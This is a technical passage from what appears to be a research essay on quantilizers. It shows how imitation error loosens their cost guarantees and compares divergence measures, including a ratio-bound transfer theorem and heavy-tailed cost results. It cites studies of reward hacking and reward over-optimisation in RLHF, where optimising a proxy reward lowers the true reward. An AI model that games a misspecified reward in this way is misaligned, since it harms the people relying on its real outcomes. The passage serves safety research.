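Researchers use these distances both to measure how far an imitator is from the human and to limit how far an agent may depart from its base distribution as it pursues its goal. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning commonly use KL to limit departure, by subtracting a penalty from the model's reward that grows with its divergence from the original model. A quantilizer's q also limits departure from the base distribution. A distance may be unsuitable for limiting the agent even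 when there is no imitation error.

Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that maximizes expected utility while keeping its total variation from the base policy below some limit. They prove that the only actions this agent takes more often than the base policy does are those with the highest utility. If the agent had raised the probability of a lower-utility action, it could move a little of that added probability to a highest-utility action. This would reduce the total variation on the first action by at least as much as it adds on the second, so the agent would stay within its limit and gain expected utility. Its original policy was therefore not optimal.

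The theorem holds when the base policy is the human distribution itself. Suppose the imitator is perfect, x again ranks highest, and the designers limit the agent to a total variation of 0.01 from the human. The agent moves 0.01 of probability from low-ranking actions to x, which raises the probability of x from one in a billion to about one in a hundred and makes the expected cost a million. A 0.01-quantilizer that selects from the same perfect imitator has an expected cost of 10, although its total variation from the human is about 0.99.

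Cohen and colleagues regard KL divergence as a safer limit, because an agent with a finite KL divergence from its base policy never does anything to which the base policy gives zero probability. This is an advantage over total variation, but KL protects less well against actions that are very rare but possible. For example, suppose only action x has any utility, and humans take it with a known probability of one in a billion. A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of about 4.6 from the human distribution, and would take x one time in ten million. Another agent with the same KL limit could take x about a quarter of the time. Doing so adds 0.25 × log(0.25/0.000000001), or about 4.8, to the divergence, and the reduced probability of the other actions subtracts about 0.2.

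The Alignment Forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* explains how the two designs are related. Rényi divergence is a family of distances with an adjustable order. At order 1 it is the KL divergence, and at infinite order it is the log of the largest ratio between the two distributions' probabilities for the same action. An agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty on the infinite-order divergence is a quantilizer. An agent with a KL penalty multiplies each action's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's score and has no fixed cap. Intermediate orders give agents between these two. The post suggests that the base distribution could be an estimate of what a human would do. That estimate can contain imitation error, and limiting the largest ratio between the agent's and the imitator's probabilities does not reduce the ratio between the imitator's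 and the human's.

### Do errors fall where utility is high?

The examples so far have all placed the error at the top of the ranking. A defender of quantilizers could fairly object that most imitation errors have nothing to do with the utility function. Many are garbled or pointless actions that would score badly, so selection would remove them.

If the errors are independent of utility, erroneous actions make up the same share of the selected region as of the whole distribution. With ε = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the probability that an action is both erroneous and in the selected region is 0.00001, and dividing by q gives a share of 0.001 again. If erroneous actions tend to have low utility, their share falls below 0.001, and the quantilizer makes fewer errors than the imitator.

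So the factor of 1/q disappears when errors and utility are unrelated, but the cost bound may still fail. If each erroneous action costs 100 million, the expected cost is 0.001 × 100 million = 100,000, far above the bound of 10. The bound holds only if the errors are also mostly harmless. If actions with that cost make up only one ten-thousandth of the error probability and the rest are harmless, the expected cost falls to 10.

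When the whole error falls on a single action, as with x, independence is also less reassuring than the average suggests. If the utility function ranks x at random, x has about a 1% chance of landing in the top hundredth. If it lands there, the quantilizer takes x up to 10% of the time, and otherwise almost never. Averaged over possible rankings, the quantilizer takes x about 0.1% of the time, but the designers have only one utility function, so they face one of these two cases rather than the average.

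The share of the quantilizer's choices that are errors depends on how strongly errors correlate with utility. Errors make up 1% of its choices if they are ten times as likely as ordinary actions to land in the top hundredth, and 10% if they all land there.

One good reason to expect some connection between imitation error, utility and cost is that the utility function leaves out certain harms, and people often avoid high-scoring actions because of those harms. Killing patients to reduce cancer rates is an example. Harmful actions are therefore likely to be common among the high-scoring actions that people avoid. If the imitator has not learned why people avoid these actions, and assigns a little probability to everything it cannot rule out, it will overestimate the probability of actions that have high utility and high cost but that humans would be very unlikely to take.

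Errors in the utility function add to this. Designers can check their scores against outcomes mainly for actions that people take, so the scores are least reliable for actions that only the imitator takes. Some of those actions will score far too high, and selection favours them. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) that optimized a policy for a simple stand-in for a more complex "real" reward. The two rewards agreed closely on the base policy's behaviour, but the real reward eventually fell as optimization moved the policy further from the base.

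Cohen and colleagues also give a more theoretical reason. A cautious learner in an unfamiliar situation should be especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour, and the behaviour that earns the most reward is often simple. A later section covers this argument and their experiments on a language model.

A small imitation error can become a large cost when the utility function ranks the affected action first. In the previous section's example, adding one to each count gave unchecked payment a probability of 1/100, when the real clerk's was one in a million. Suppose the designers' utility function counts invoices paid per hour. Paying unchecked is faster, so it ranks first and makes up the entire top 1% from which a 0.01-quantilizer samples. The system therefore pays every invoice unchecked, while the cost bound for the real clerk would have allowed at most one in ten thousand. If the utility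 function counts correct payments instead, checking ranks first and the system always checks. Both systems use the same imitator, so its total variation and forward KL are the same in both cases.

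## Which condition on the imitator makes the cost bound hold for the human?

The costly action in the previous section did so much damage because the imitator took it a million times as often as the human. When the action is rare, such a ratio barely increases total variation or forward KL. If the ratio is capped, the cost bound holds for the human again, but with a larger factor.

### The transfer theorem

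The ratio bound M is the largest value of γ̂(x)/γ(x) over all actions x. Both distributions add up to 1, so M is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the imitator is perfect. If the imitator might take some action that the human never would, M is infinite. When M is finite, a quantilizer that selects from the imitator satisfies

E_Q[c] ≤ (M/q) × E_γ[c]

for every utility function and every non-negative cost function. This is a derivation, not a result that the literature on quantilizers appears to state, but it adds only one step to Taylor's proof. The quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the imitator does, so Q(x) ≤ γ̂(x)/q. The imitator makes no action more than M times as likely as the human does, so γ̂(x)/q ≤ Mγ(x)/q. Multiplying by c(x), which is never negative, and summing over all actions gives the result. The practical version, which takes the best of 1/q samples,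 has the same cap and obeys the same bound.

Suppose M = 3, q = 0.01 and the human's expected cost is 0.1. A quantilizer that selected from the human distribution would have a ceiling of 0.1/0.01 = 10 on its expected cost. With the imitator, the ceiling is 3 × 0.1/0.01 = 30. The designers can restore the ceiling of 10 by multiplying q by M, which raises it to 0.03, but this makes the system less useful. If the human and the imitator would both choose an excellent plan one time in a thousand, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses it up to 10% of the time and a 0.03-quantilizer only up to 3.3%. With M = 100, restoring the ceiling would require q = 1, which is plain imitation, and with a larger M no value of q would restore it.

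The theorem's bound does not depend on the highest possible cost, so it is much stronger than the earlier guarantees when disasters are rare. For the human whose rare disasters have an expected cost of 1, the total variation bound allowed an imitator an expected cost of about 58,000, even without selection. With M = 3, the imitator's expected cost without selection is at most 3.

Carey's version of the optimality result for quantilizers helps to interpret the factor M/q. With M = 3 and q = 0.01, the system's worst case can be as bad as that of a quantilizer that selects from the human distribution with q = 0.01/3, or about 0.0033. Designers who set q to 0.01 may therefore get only the cost guarantee of a 0.0033-quantilizer, with no more expected utility than that quantilizer would have.

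His guarantee for hidden effects that can also be good still holds with q/M in place of q. In the earlier example of 99 plans with hidden benefits and one with a hidden harm, suppose the imitator picks the harmful plan 3% of the time instead of 1%, and the utility function ranks it first. A 0.1-quantilizer then picks that plan 30% of the time, and the average hidden effect is 0.3 × (−595) + 0.7 × 5 = −175, compared with −55 with a perfect imitator.

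The factor is also M/q if selection comes before imitation, as in Carey's experiments, where the network learned only from the top-scoring recordings. M then has to measure the network against the selected human behaviour, and the network has fewer recordings to learn from.

### Capping the ratio when both distributions are known

Some current methods already cap probability ratios to keep an agent safe. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a policy that is known to be safe and a new one optimized for performance. They use the identity

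E_new[loss] = E_safe[(new probability/safe probability) × loss],

which lets them estimate the new policy's expected loss from data that the safe policy has already produced. They then use those data to choose a cap on the ratio that keeps the expected loss below the user's limit. The system samples from the two policies and rejects some samples, so that the actions it takes respect the cap.

If we replace the safe policy with the human and the new policy with the imitator, the identity gives E_γ̂[c] ≤ M × E_γ[c], the part of the transfer theorem that concerns imitation. But Prinster and colleagues' system can compute the probability of any action under both of its policies, and nobody can compute the probability that the human would take a given action. Their safe policy may itself be a model fitted to known safe actions. Its imitation errors cause them no difficulty, because they measure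 the losses that occur when the model acts, and these include the effects of those errors.

Designers of a quantilizer could also measure the imitator's expected cost directly and skip the comparison with the human. This is reasonable for harms that are common and easy to recognize, such as false claims in answers to medical questions, one of the cases that Prinster and colleagues test. It is much less practical for a one-in-a-million disaster, which would take millions of trials to measure, or for a harm that nobody has thought to look for.

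### Is the condition necessary?

Essentially no weaker condition on the imitator gives the theorem's guarantee when costs are unknown and the utility function is arbitrary. The proof uses the same kind of adversary as the proof that quantilizers are optimal.

Suppose the ratio exceeds M for every action in some set A, and let γ(A) and γ̂(A) be the total probabilities that the human and the imitator give A. The adversary gives each action in A a cost of 1/γ(A) and every other action a cost of zero, so the human's expected cost is 1. It also chooses a utility function that ranks the actions in A first. If γ̂(A) is at most q, the quantilizer keeps all of A and takes an action from it with probability γ̂(A)/q. Its expected cost is therefore γ̂(A)/(γ(A) × q), which is more than M/q. If γ(A) is zero, the human's expected cost is zero however harmful the actions in A are, but the quantilizer's expected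 cost can be arbitrarily large.

If γ̂(A) exceeds q, the adversary can drop actions from A until the total is at most q. The ratio still exceeds M for each remaining action, so the argument still works. It fails only when every action in A has a probability above q by itself.

The clerk example illustrates this exception. The clerk pays unchecked 1% of the time and the imitator does so 5% of the time, so the ratio is 5. The clerk's expected cost is again 1. If the utility function ranks paying unchecked first, the quantilizer always pays unchecked at both q = 0.05 and q = 0.01, and its expected cost is 100. At q = 0.05, that is five times Taylor's ceiling of 20 for the human distribution, the most that a ratio of 5 allows. At q = 0.01, the ceiling is 100, so the quantilizer does not exceed it.

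The exact condition is that the smaller of γ̂(x) and q must be at most Mγ(x) for every action x. The limit at q applies because a single action can't fill more than the whole selected region. An action that the human takes at least a fraction q of the time can therefore never violate the original bound, however much the imitator overestimates its probability. This helps with everyday actions but is of little use for rare disasters. If the human takes an action one time in a billion, the imitator takes it 2% of the time, and q is 0.01, the limit at q only reduces the relevant factor from 20 million to 10 million.

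When actions form a continuum, no single action has a positive probability, so the exception disappears. The ratio then compares probability densities, and M is its largest value apart from any set of actions to which the imitator gives zero probability. This can be a very strict requirement. The earlier imitator that sets a robot's joint 0.0001 away from the expert's value has an infinite M, although the difference may be harmless. (The next section considers costs that can't change abruptly between neighbouring actions, along with other restrictions that allow a weaker condition.)

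### When the utility function is fixed

In the necessity proof, the adversary chooses the utility function, but a real system has a particular one. The quantilizer only takes actions in the selected region, so the ratio needs to be at most M only there, and errors on low-utility actions no longer matter.

The ratio in the selected region depends on the utility function, as the two invoice systems at the end of the previous section show. If the utility function counts correct payments, the region contains only checking, which the imitator does slightly less often than the clerk, and the ratio is 0.99. If it counts invoices per hour, the region contains only unchecked payments, and the ratio is 10,000. A guarantee of this kind therefore applies to a specific pair of imitator and utility function, and designers who revise the utility function have to establish the condition again for the new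 region.

Restricting the condition to the selected region also suggests a simple test. If the ratio is at most M throughout the region, summing over the region shows that the human takes actions in it at least q/M of the time. Suppose q is 0.01 and only one human action in 10,000 falls in the region. The human's probability of the region is then a hundredth of the imitator's, so M must be at least 100. Designers can learn this without computing the human's probability for any particular action.

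But passing the test does not guarantee that the cost bound holds for the human. In the previous section's example of the one-in-a-billion action, the human's actions fall in the 0.01-quantilizer's selected region about 0.9% of the time, close to the ideal 1%. Yet the imitator is still a million times as likely as the human to take the dangerous action in that region. The test compares only the region's total probability under the human and under the imitator, and a large relative error on a rare action barely changes these totals.

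### When the set of catastrophes is fixed

If the designers care about only one set of outcomes, it is enough to bound the imitator's total probability on that set relative to the human's. Suppose all actions in a catastrophic set C have the same cost and all other actions cost nothing. The expected cost is then this cost times the probability of C, so the cost bound holds with factor M/q whenever γ̂(C) ≤ Mγ(C), even if the imitator distributes the probability within C quite differently from the human.

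Suppose there are a thousand ways to cause a market crash, and a human trader has a one-in-a-billion chance of using each, so the total probability of the trader causing a crash is one in a million. The imitator has learned only one of these ways and uses it with a probability of two in a million. The ratio of the imitator's probability to the trader's is 2,000 for that action but only 2 for crashes as a whole. A 0.01-quantilizer that selects from the imitator's distribution therefore causes a crash with a probability of at most one in 5,000, compared with at most one in 10,000 if it selected from the trader's own distribution.

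If the costs within C differ, the imitator may shift probability within C toward the worst catastrophes, which loosens the bound by at most the ratio of the highest cost to the lowest. If the worst crash is ten times as bad as the mildest, the overall factor is at most 10M/q.

If the utility function and the set of catastrophes are both fixed, the only requirement is that the imitator's probability of taking a catastrophic action in the selected region be at most M times the human's probability of taking any catastrophic action. No weaker condition would suffice, because the quantilizer's probability of catastrophe is exactly the imitator's probability above, divided by q.

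Limiting harm only in a chosen area resembles "targeted-impact" quantilization, an idea in Taylor's paper that MIRI mentions briefly. The designers specify a restricted domain in which the quantilizer must have low impact, hoping to keep more of the benefits of maximizing than if they required low impact everywhere.

However, a quantilizer's main attraction is that it should also protect against harms nobody has listed. Without a list, the condition has to hold for every possible set C, which is just as demanding as the condition on single actions, because every single action is itself a set and the ratio of two totals can't exceed the largest ratio among the actions that make them up. *Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (2018) includes the same fact for ratios in both directions: the largest difference between two distributions' log probabilities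 is the same for sets of outcomes as for single outcomes.

### The two directions of the ratio

The human-to-imitator ratio γ(x)/γ̂(x), the inverse of the ratio used so far, shows whether the imitator can produce what the human does. If this ratio is at most 2 everywhere, the imitator chooses a plan at least one time in two thousand when the human chooses it one time in a thousand. The plan then appears in at least 4.9% of batches of a hundred samples, compared with 9.5% for a perfect imitator. Limiting this ratio therefore protects the system's usefulness, but it doesn't bound the cost.

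One imperfect imitator imitates a human who picks uniformly among 100 plans, but it has learned only 50 of them and picks uniformly among those. Another is the previous section's imitator, with its millionfold error.

| | Knows half the plans | Takes the costly action too often |
|---|---|---|
| Largest imitator-to-human ratio (M) | 2 | 1 million |
| Largest human-to-imitator ratio | infinite | 1.001 |
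| Total variation | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.001 |

The first imitator scores terribly on the usual measures and the second scores extremely well, but only the first gives a useful cost bound. Suppose one of the first imitator's 50 plans has a cost of 100 and every other plan has a cost of 0, so the human's expected cost is 1. A 0.1-quantilizer picks among the imitator's top five plans, so its expected cost is at most 0.2 × 100 = 20, twice the bound that Taylor's theorem would give for quantilizing the human distribution. However, the best plan may be among the 50 that the imitator never learned.

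The second imitator is only 0.1% less likely than the human to take each ordinary action, so the ratio of the human's probability to the imitator's is never above about 1.001. But the imitator is a million times more likely than the human to take the costly action. An upper limit on the ratio doesn't rule this out, because the ratio for that action is only one in a million.

Training on log loss reduces the forward KL, so it mainly reduces error in the direction that matters for usefulness. The results on "coverage" in language models, discussed in a later section, also concern this direction. An imitator designed to keep cost low should instead avoid overestimating any action's probability. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) estimates probabilities conservatively and, with the remaining probability, asks the human to act.

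A very cautious imitator can satisfy the cost condition and still be useless. If an imitator of the clerk always checks invoices, its M is only 1/0.99, or about 1.01, but a quantilizer using it has only one action to choose from.

### Rényi divergence of infinite order

The ratio bound corresponds to one of the Rényi divergences that the previous section introduced. For an order α above 1, the formula is

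D_α(γ̂‖γ) = 1/(α − 1) × log of the sum of γ̂(x) × [γ̂(x)/γ(x)]^(α−1).

At order 1 this becomes the reverse KL. As α grows, the power gives more and more weight to the actions with the largest ratios, until only the very largest matters. The limit, D_∞(γ̂‖γ), is log M. (A later section considers what finite orders can guarantee.)

Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that the divergence never decreases as the order rises. An M of 3 therefore limits the reverse KL to log 3, or about 1.1 nats, but a small reverse KL does not limit M. They also note that the infinite-order divergence is called worst-case regret in data compression. An ideal code gives shorter descriptions to more likely actions. If M is 3, a code designed for the human's actions needs at most 1.6 bits more for any action than a code designed for the imitator's. For the costly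 action in the previous section, the human's code needs 20 bits more.

This divergence also repairs the failure of the triangle inequality. For any action, the ratio of the quantilizer's probability to the human's is the product of two other ratios, quantilizer to imitator and imitator to human. Taking logs of the largest values gives

D_∞(Q‖γ) ≤ D_∞(Q‖γ̂) + D_∞(γ̂‖γ) ≤ log(1/q) + log M.

With q = 0.01 and M = 3, the sum is 4.6 + 1.1 = 5.7, the log of 300. KL divergence gives no such guarantee. In the one-in-a-billion example, the quantilizer's KL divergence from the human was only 6.0, but its infinite-order divergence is 18.4. That is the log of 100 million, the factor by which the quantilizer raises the probability of the costly action.

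Van Erven and Harremoës show that conditioning a distribution on an event produces a Rényi divergence from the original equal to minus the log of the event's probability, whatever the order. A quantilizer that keeps exactly the top fraction q of the imitator's distribution is such a conditional distribution, so its KL divergence and its infinite-order divergence from the imitator are both log(1/q). The choice between these two divergences therefore matters a great deal when we describe the imitation error, but not when we describe the selection step.

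The Alignment Forum post in the previous section derived quantilizers from a penalty on this divergence. The transfer theorem requires a limit of the same kind on the imitator relative to the human. If training limited imitation error with one distance and the agent limited selection with another, the two limits would not combine in this way.

Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any individual, limits the same quantity. A randomized procedure has ε-differential privacy if adding or removing one person's record makes no output more than e^ε times as likely. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (2017) restates this as a limit of ε on the infinite-order Rényi divergence between the outputs for any two datasets that differ by one record, and *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) calls this divergence the max-divergence. An imitator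 with M = 3 meets the corresponding limit with ε = log 3, about 1.1.

The strict measure is chosen for a similar reason in both cases. The publisher of a statistic cannot foresee everything that others may do with it, but a limit on the ratio for every output also limits it for every consequence of the output. The limit is harder to achieve for an imitator. A publisher can add noise to the result and prove from the procedure itself that the limit holds. The designers of an imitator control only γ̂, so they would have to show that it stays within a factor of M of a human distribution they can't compute.

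### Plans of many steps

The ratio bound is much harder to meet when one action is a long plan or text, because the imitator-to-human ratios for each choice multiply. The probabilities of the environment's responses are the same for both, so they cancel. If the ratio is at most 1.01 at every step, in every situation, the ratio for a 500-step plan can be as high as 1.01^500, or about 145. For a 0.01-quantilizer that ranks whole plans, this raises the factor in the cost bound from 100 to about 14,500.

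For independent steps, this upper limit is tight. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that Rényi divergences of every order, including infinity, add up exactly over independent steps, and *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) gives the same rule for orders from 1 upwards. If the largest ratio at each step is 1.01, the plan that combines the most overestimated choice at each step reaches the full factor of 145. By the same rule in differential privacy, 500 independent releases, each with ε = 0.01, together have ε = 5, which allows a factor of 148.

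Keeping M at 3 for a whole plan of 500 steps would require a ratio of at most 1.0022 at each step. Many people would consider a ratio of 1.1 per step a small error, but over the whole plan the factor could reach about 5 × 10^20, which would make the guarantee worthless.

Few plans come near these limits. Suppose the human chooses between two options at each step with equal probability, and the imitator chooses the first option 50.5% of the time. Only the plan that takes the first option all 500 times is 145 times as likely under the imitator as under the human. If a catastrophe happens whenever the first option comes up at least 300 times, the imitator is less than three times as likely as the human to cause it. If the set of catastrophes is known, this smaller ratio is enough for the cost bound.

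The total is also smaller if harm adds up over the steps. If no choice affects later situations, the imitator's expected total harm before selection is at most 1.01 times the human's, however long the plan. If choices do affect later situations, the expected harm at step t can be up to 1.01^t times the human's. If the human's expected harm is the same at each of the 500 steps, the total can be up to 29 times as high. Selecting whole plans multiplies either figure by at most 1/q. As with selection over several steps, the designers can use the smaller factor only if they are confident that no serious harm depends on a particular combination of choices.

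Selecting separately at each step weakens the bound further, because the selection factor and the imitation error both multiply across steps. Suppose a system makes two choices and keeps the top eighth of its options each time, and the imitator gives an option up to 1.5 times the probability a human would. A particular pair of choices can then become (8 × 1.5)² = 144 times as likely as under the human distribution. If the system instead ranks whole pairs and keeps the top eighth, the limit is 8 × 1.5² = 18, because the factor of 8 applies only once, though the imitator's errors still multiply.

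## Can a weaker condition suffice when something is known about the costs?

The ratio bound has to be strict because an adversary can assign an enormous cost to the action whose probability the imitator overestimates most. Designers often know enough to rule out such costs, such as the maximum cost of a single action or the usual spread of costs. The more they know, the weaker the measure of imitation error they can use in place of M.

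Every derivation starts from Taylor's bound for the imitator, E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ̂[c]/q, and then limits the imitator's expected cost using facts about the costs of human actions. From top to bottom in the table, the assumptions about costs get weaker, at least for p below 2, and the error measures get stricter.

| Known about costs under the human distribution | Error measure that suffices | Limit on the quantilizer's expected cost |
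|---|---|---|
| No cost exceeds B | Total variation | (E_γ[c] + B × TV)/q |
| E_γ[e^(tc)] for some t > 0 | Reverse KL | (KL(γ̂‖γ) + log E_γ[e^(tc)])/(tq) |
| The mean and the standard deviation σ | Chi-squared divergence | (E_γ[c] + σ√χ²)/q |
| The average of c^p for some p > 1 | Rényi divergence of order α = p/(p − 1) | e^(D_α/p) × (E_γ[c^p])^(1/p)/q |
| Only the mean | Ratio bound M | M × E_γ[c]/q |

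The last row is the transfer theorem from the previous section.

### Costs with a known maximum

If no cost exceeds B, the imitator's expected cost is at most E_γ[c] + B × TV, as we saw for an imitator without selection. Dividing this by q gives the limit in the first row. Suppose B is 1,000, the total variation is 0.001, q is 0.01 and the human's expected cost is 0.1. The limit is then (0.1 + 1)/0.01 = 110. With a perfect imitator it would be 10, so imitation error accounts for 100 of the 110.

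Adding demonstrations reduces the total variation only slowly. Under Foster and colleagues' guarantee with a million candidate models, lowering the limit to 40 by reducing the total variation would take about 370 million demonstrations. The inequality based on the Hellinger distance, E_γ̂[c] ≤ 2E_γ[c] + 2B × h², gives the same limit with about 340,000.

Lowering B may be even easier. If the system can't lose more than 100 on any action, the limit of 110 falls to 20 without any improvement in the imitator. But B has to cover every harm an action can do, including harms nobody has listed. A ceiling on payments, for example, does not limit the damage from leaking the customer records.

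For the earlier one-in-a-billion action that costs 100 million, the first row gives a limit of 10 million, which the 0.01-quantilizer in that example reached.

### What does a small reverse KL allow?

The second row uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, a standard result in probability theory. Take any t above zero and reweight the human distribution towards costly actions, so that each action has probability γ(x)e^(tc(x))/Z, where Z = E_γ[e^(tc)] makes the probabilities add up to 1. The KL divergence of the imitator from this reweighted distribution is

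KL(γ̂‖γ) − t × E_γ̂[c] + log Z.

KL divergence is never negative, so E_γ̂[c] is at most (KL(γ̂‖γ) + log Z)/t. The designers can choose the t that gives the tightest bound.

Suppose the costs of the human's actions follow an exponential distribution with mean 0.1, so that costs above 1 occur about one time in 22,000. If the reverse KL is 0.1 nats, the best choice of t is about 3.4, and the imitator's expected cost is at most 0.152. With q = 0.01, the bound on the quantilizer's expected cost rises only from 10 to about 15.

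As with an agent under a KL limit, a finite reverse KL rules out actions that are impossible for the human but constrains very rare actions much less. Suppose again that the human takes action x one time in a billion, and that the reverse KL is 0.1 nats. The imitator can then take x with probability 0.0068. Action x adds 0.0068 × log(0.0068/0.000000001) = 0.107 to the KL, and the slightly lower probability of everything else subtracts 0.007. If x has the highest utility, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it 68% of the time. If x has a cost of 100 million, the quantilizer's expected cost is 68 million. With a perfect imitator, it would be at most 10.

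Making x rarer for the human hardly helps, because KL depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If the human takes x once in 10^18 times instead of once in 10^9, the imitator's highest possible probability of taking x falls only from 0.0068 to 0.0029. Designers would need a reverse KL of at most about 1.3 × 10^-9 to guarantee, from the reverse KL alone, that the imitator takes a one-in-a-billion action no more than three times as often as the human.

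This is consistent with the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. A cost of 100 million is finite, so E_γ[e^(tc)] is finite too, but it is extremely large unless t is tiny. With the best t, the inequality bounds the expected cost at 68 million.

### Heavy-tailed costs

A distribution is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. For heavy-tailed costs, E_γ[e^(tc)] is infinite for every positive t, so the second row gives no limit.

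*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the theorem covers distributions over any numbers, including the costs of a human's and an imitator's actions. So if the human's costs are heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence alone can't bound the imitator's expected cost.

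The proof moves a little probability far into the tail. Giving values above some large T a total probability of a/T is enough to raise the mean by about a. The resulting KL divergence is roughly a/T times log(1/p), where p is the original probability of those values. In a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than T, so the divergence falls towards zero as T increases.

Suppose the human takes an action that costs more than x with probability (0.05/x)², for x above 0.05. The human's expected cost is again 0.1. One imitator has a reverse KL of 0.00002 and takes actions that cost more than a million with probability one in a million, which adds 2 to its expected cost. Another has a lower reverse KL, 0.000003, but takes actions that cost more than a billion with probability one in ten million, which adds 200. If the utility function ranks these actions first, a 0.01-quantilizer has an expected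 cost of at least 200 with the first imitator and 20,000 with the second.

For light-tailed distributions, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that a limit on the KL divergence also limits the mean, and that the change in the mean shrinks to zero as the divergence does. They therefore examined the tails of the scores that two open reward models gave to 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one result on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. A model that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

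This is somewhat reassuring about the rewards developers train on today, but a neural network's scores are poor evidence about the size of real harms. Developers can also clip a reward to a fixed range, which doesn't limit the real harm. Clipping can be a problem even for rewards. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account, and that financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

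They also study an agent that picks at random among actions whose score exceeds a threshold, which is how a quantilizer works. Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error whose tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected actions falls back to that of the base distribution. Lowering q too far would then loosen the cost bound without making the system more useful. If the error's tail is instead very light and the true value has no ceiling, the average true value grows without limit.

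Independence is a strong assumption, since errors in the utility function probably depend on an action's true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and report that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error are light-tailed. This seems to conflict with an example from Kwa and colleagues, in which the error is light-tailed but occurs only for actions of middling value, so selecting for a very high score mostly selects those actions.

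### Chi-squared divergence and higher orders

The third row replaces the log of the imitator-to-human ratio with the ratio itself. The chi-squared divergence χ²(γ̂‖γ) is the average ratio over the imitator's actions, minus one. (Foster and colleagues' condition on a class of models used this divergence in the other direction.) The imitator that takes x one time in a thousand, when the human takes it one time in a billion, has a reverse KL of only 0.013 but a chi-squared divergence of 1,000.

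To derive the limit, write the imitator's expected cost minus the human's as

sum of γ(x) × [γ̂(x)/γ(x) − 1] × (c(x) − E_γ[c]).

The difference between the imitation's expected cost and the human's is the average, over the human's actions, of the likelihood ratio (imitation to human) minus 1, multiplied by the cost minus its mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this difference is at most σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the cost under the human's distribution and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the imitation from the human. If σ = 1, χ² = 0.01 and the human's expected cost is 0.1, a 0.01-quantilizer's expected cost is at most (0.1 + 0.1)/0.01 = 20.

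Hölder's inequality generalizes this step. If 1/α + 1/p = 1, the average of (γ̂(x)/γ(x)) · c(x) is at most the α-th root of the average of (γ̂(x)/γ(x))^α times the p-th root of the average of c(x)^p. By the definition of Rényi divergence, the first factor is e^(D_α/p), which gives the fourth row. As p falls towards 1, α rises to infinity and the bound becomes the one in the last row.

In the power-law example, the average of c^p is finite only for p below 2. The standard deviation is therefore infinite, so a bound on chi-squared divergence doesn't limit the quantilizer's expected cost. Choosing p = 1.5 requires a bound on the divergence of order 3. If that divergence is 0.1, a 0.01-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 13.5, whereas a bound on reverse KL allowed any expected cost.

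The order matters a great deal for rare events. The next table shows the highest probability of x that each order allows when the divergence is 0.1 and the human takes x, at a cost of 100 million, one time in a billion.

| Order | Imitator takes x | 0.01-quantilizer takes x | Expected cost from x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reverse KL) | 0.0068 | 68% | 68 million |
| 2 (log of 1 + χ²) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
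| 3 | 6 in 10 million | 6 in 100,000 | 6,000 |
| 11 | 7 in a billion | 7 in 10 million | 69 |
| Infinite (log M) | 1.1 in a billion | 1.1 in 10 million | 11 |

Research on reward misspecification has reached chi-squared by a similar argument, though it limits the agent's departure from its base policy, not the imitator's departure from a human. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the stated reward has some correlation r with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour, and prove a lower bound on the agent's true reward with a penalty proportional to √((1 − r²)χ²). Their χ² compares how often the agent and the base policy reach each combination of situation and action, because small changes in how actions are chosen can lead to very different situations later.

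They tested chi-squared and KL penalties in five simulated tasks, including traffic control, insulin dosing and RLHF. With the best settings for each penalty, chi-squared achieved a higher true reward in four tasks, and KL did better in the pandemic simulation. Some differences were small. In RLHF, the true reward was 16.9 with chi-squared, 16.8 with KL, 16.4 for the base policy and 9.2 without any penalty. Like Carey's experiments with quantilizers, these tests compare average rewards and could hardly detect one-in-a-billion disasters.

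*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows how the penalty limits the agent. Let R be the highest reward and β the strength of the penalty. Up to constant factors, an agent with a chi-squared penalty (mixed with a little KL for technical reasons) makes no response more than 1 + R/β times as likely as the base policy does, while an agent with a pure KL penalty can make a response e^(R/β) times as likely. If R/β is 10, these factors are 11 and about 22,000. The chi-squared agent's cap is much like a quantilizer's 1/q, and neither cap addresses errors in the base policy.

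Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained an agent against the worst true reward with a given correlation. The solution again has a chi-squared penalty, with a correction for the stated reward. The result covers only behaviour that is possible under the base policy, because the correlation does not constrain the true reward of any other behaviour, and an adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low. The same gap arises for an imitator that might take an action the human would never take, which makes χ²(γ̂‖γ) infinite.

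When the tail of the costs is heavier than exponential but still light enough that every moment is finite, a limit on the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 is enough. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves the corresponding result for RLHF, that under such tails a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence prevents the unbounded inflation of reward that a KL limit permits. Power-law tails need higher orders, and the required order rises without limit as the tail approaches the point where the mean becomes infinite.

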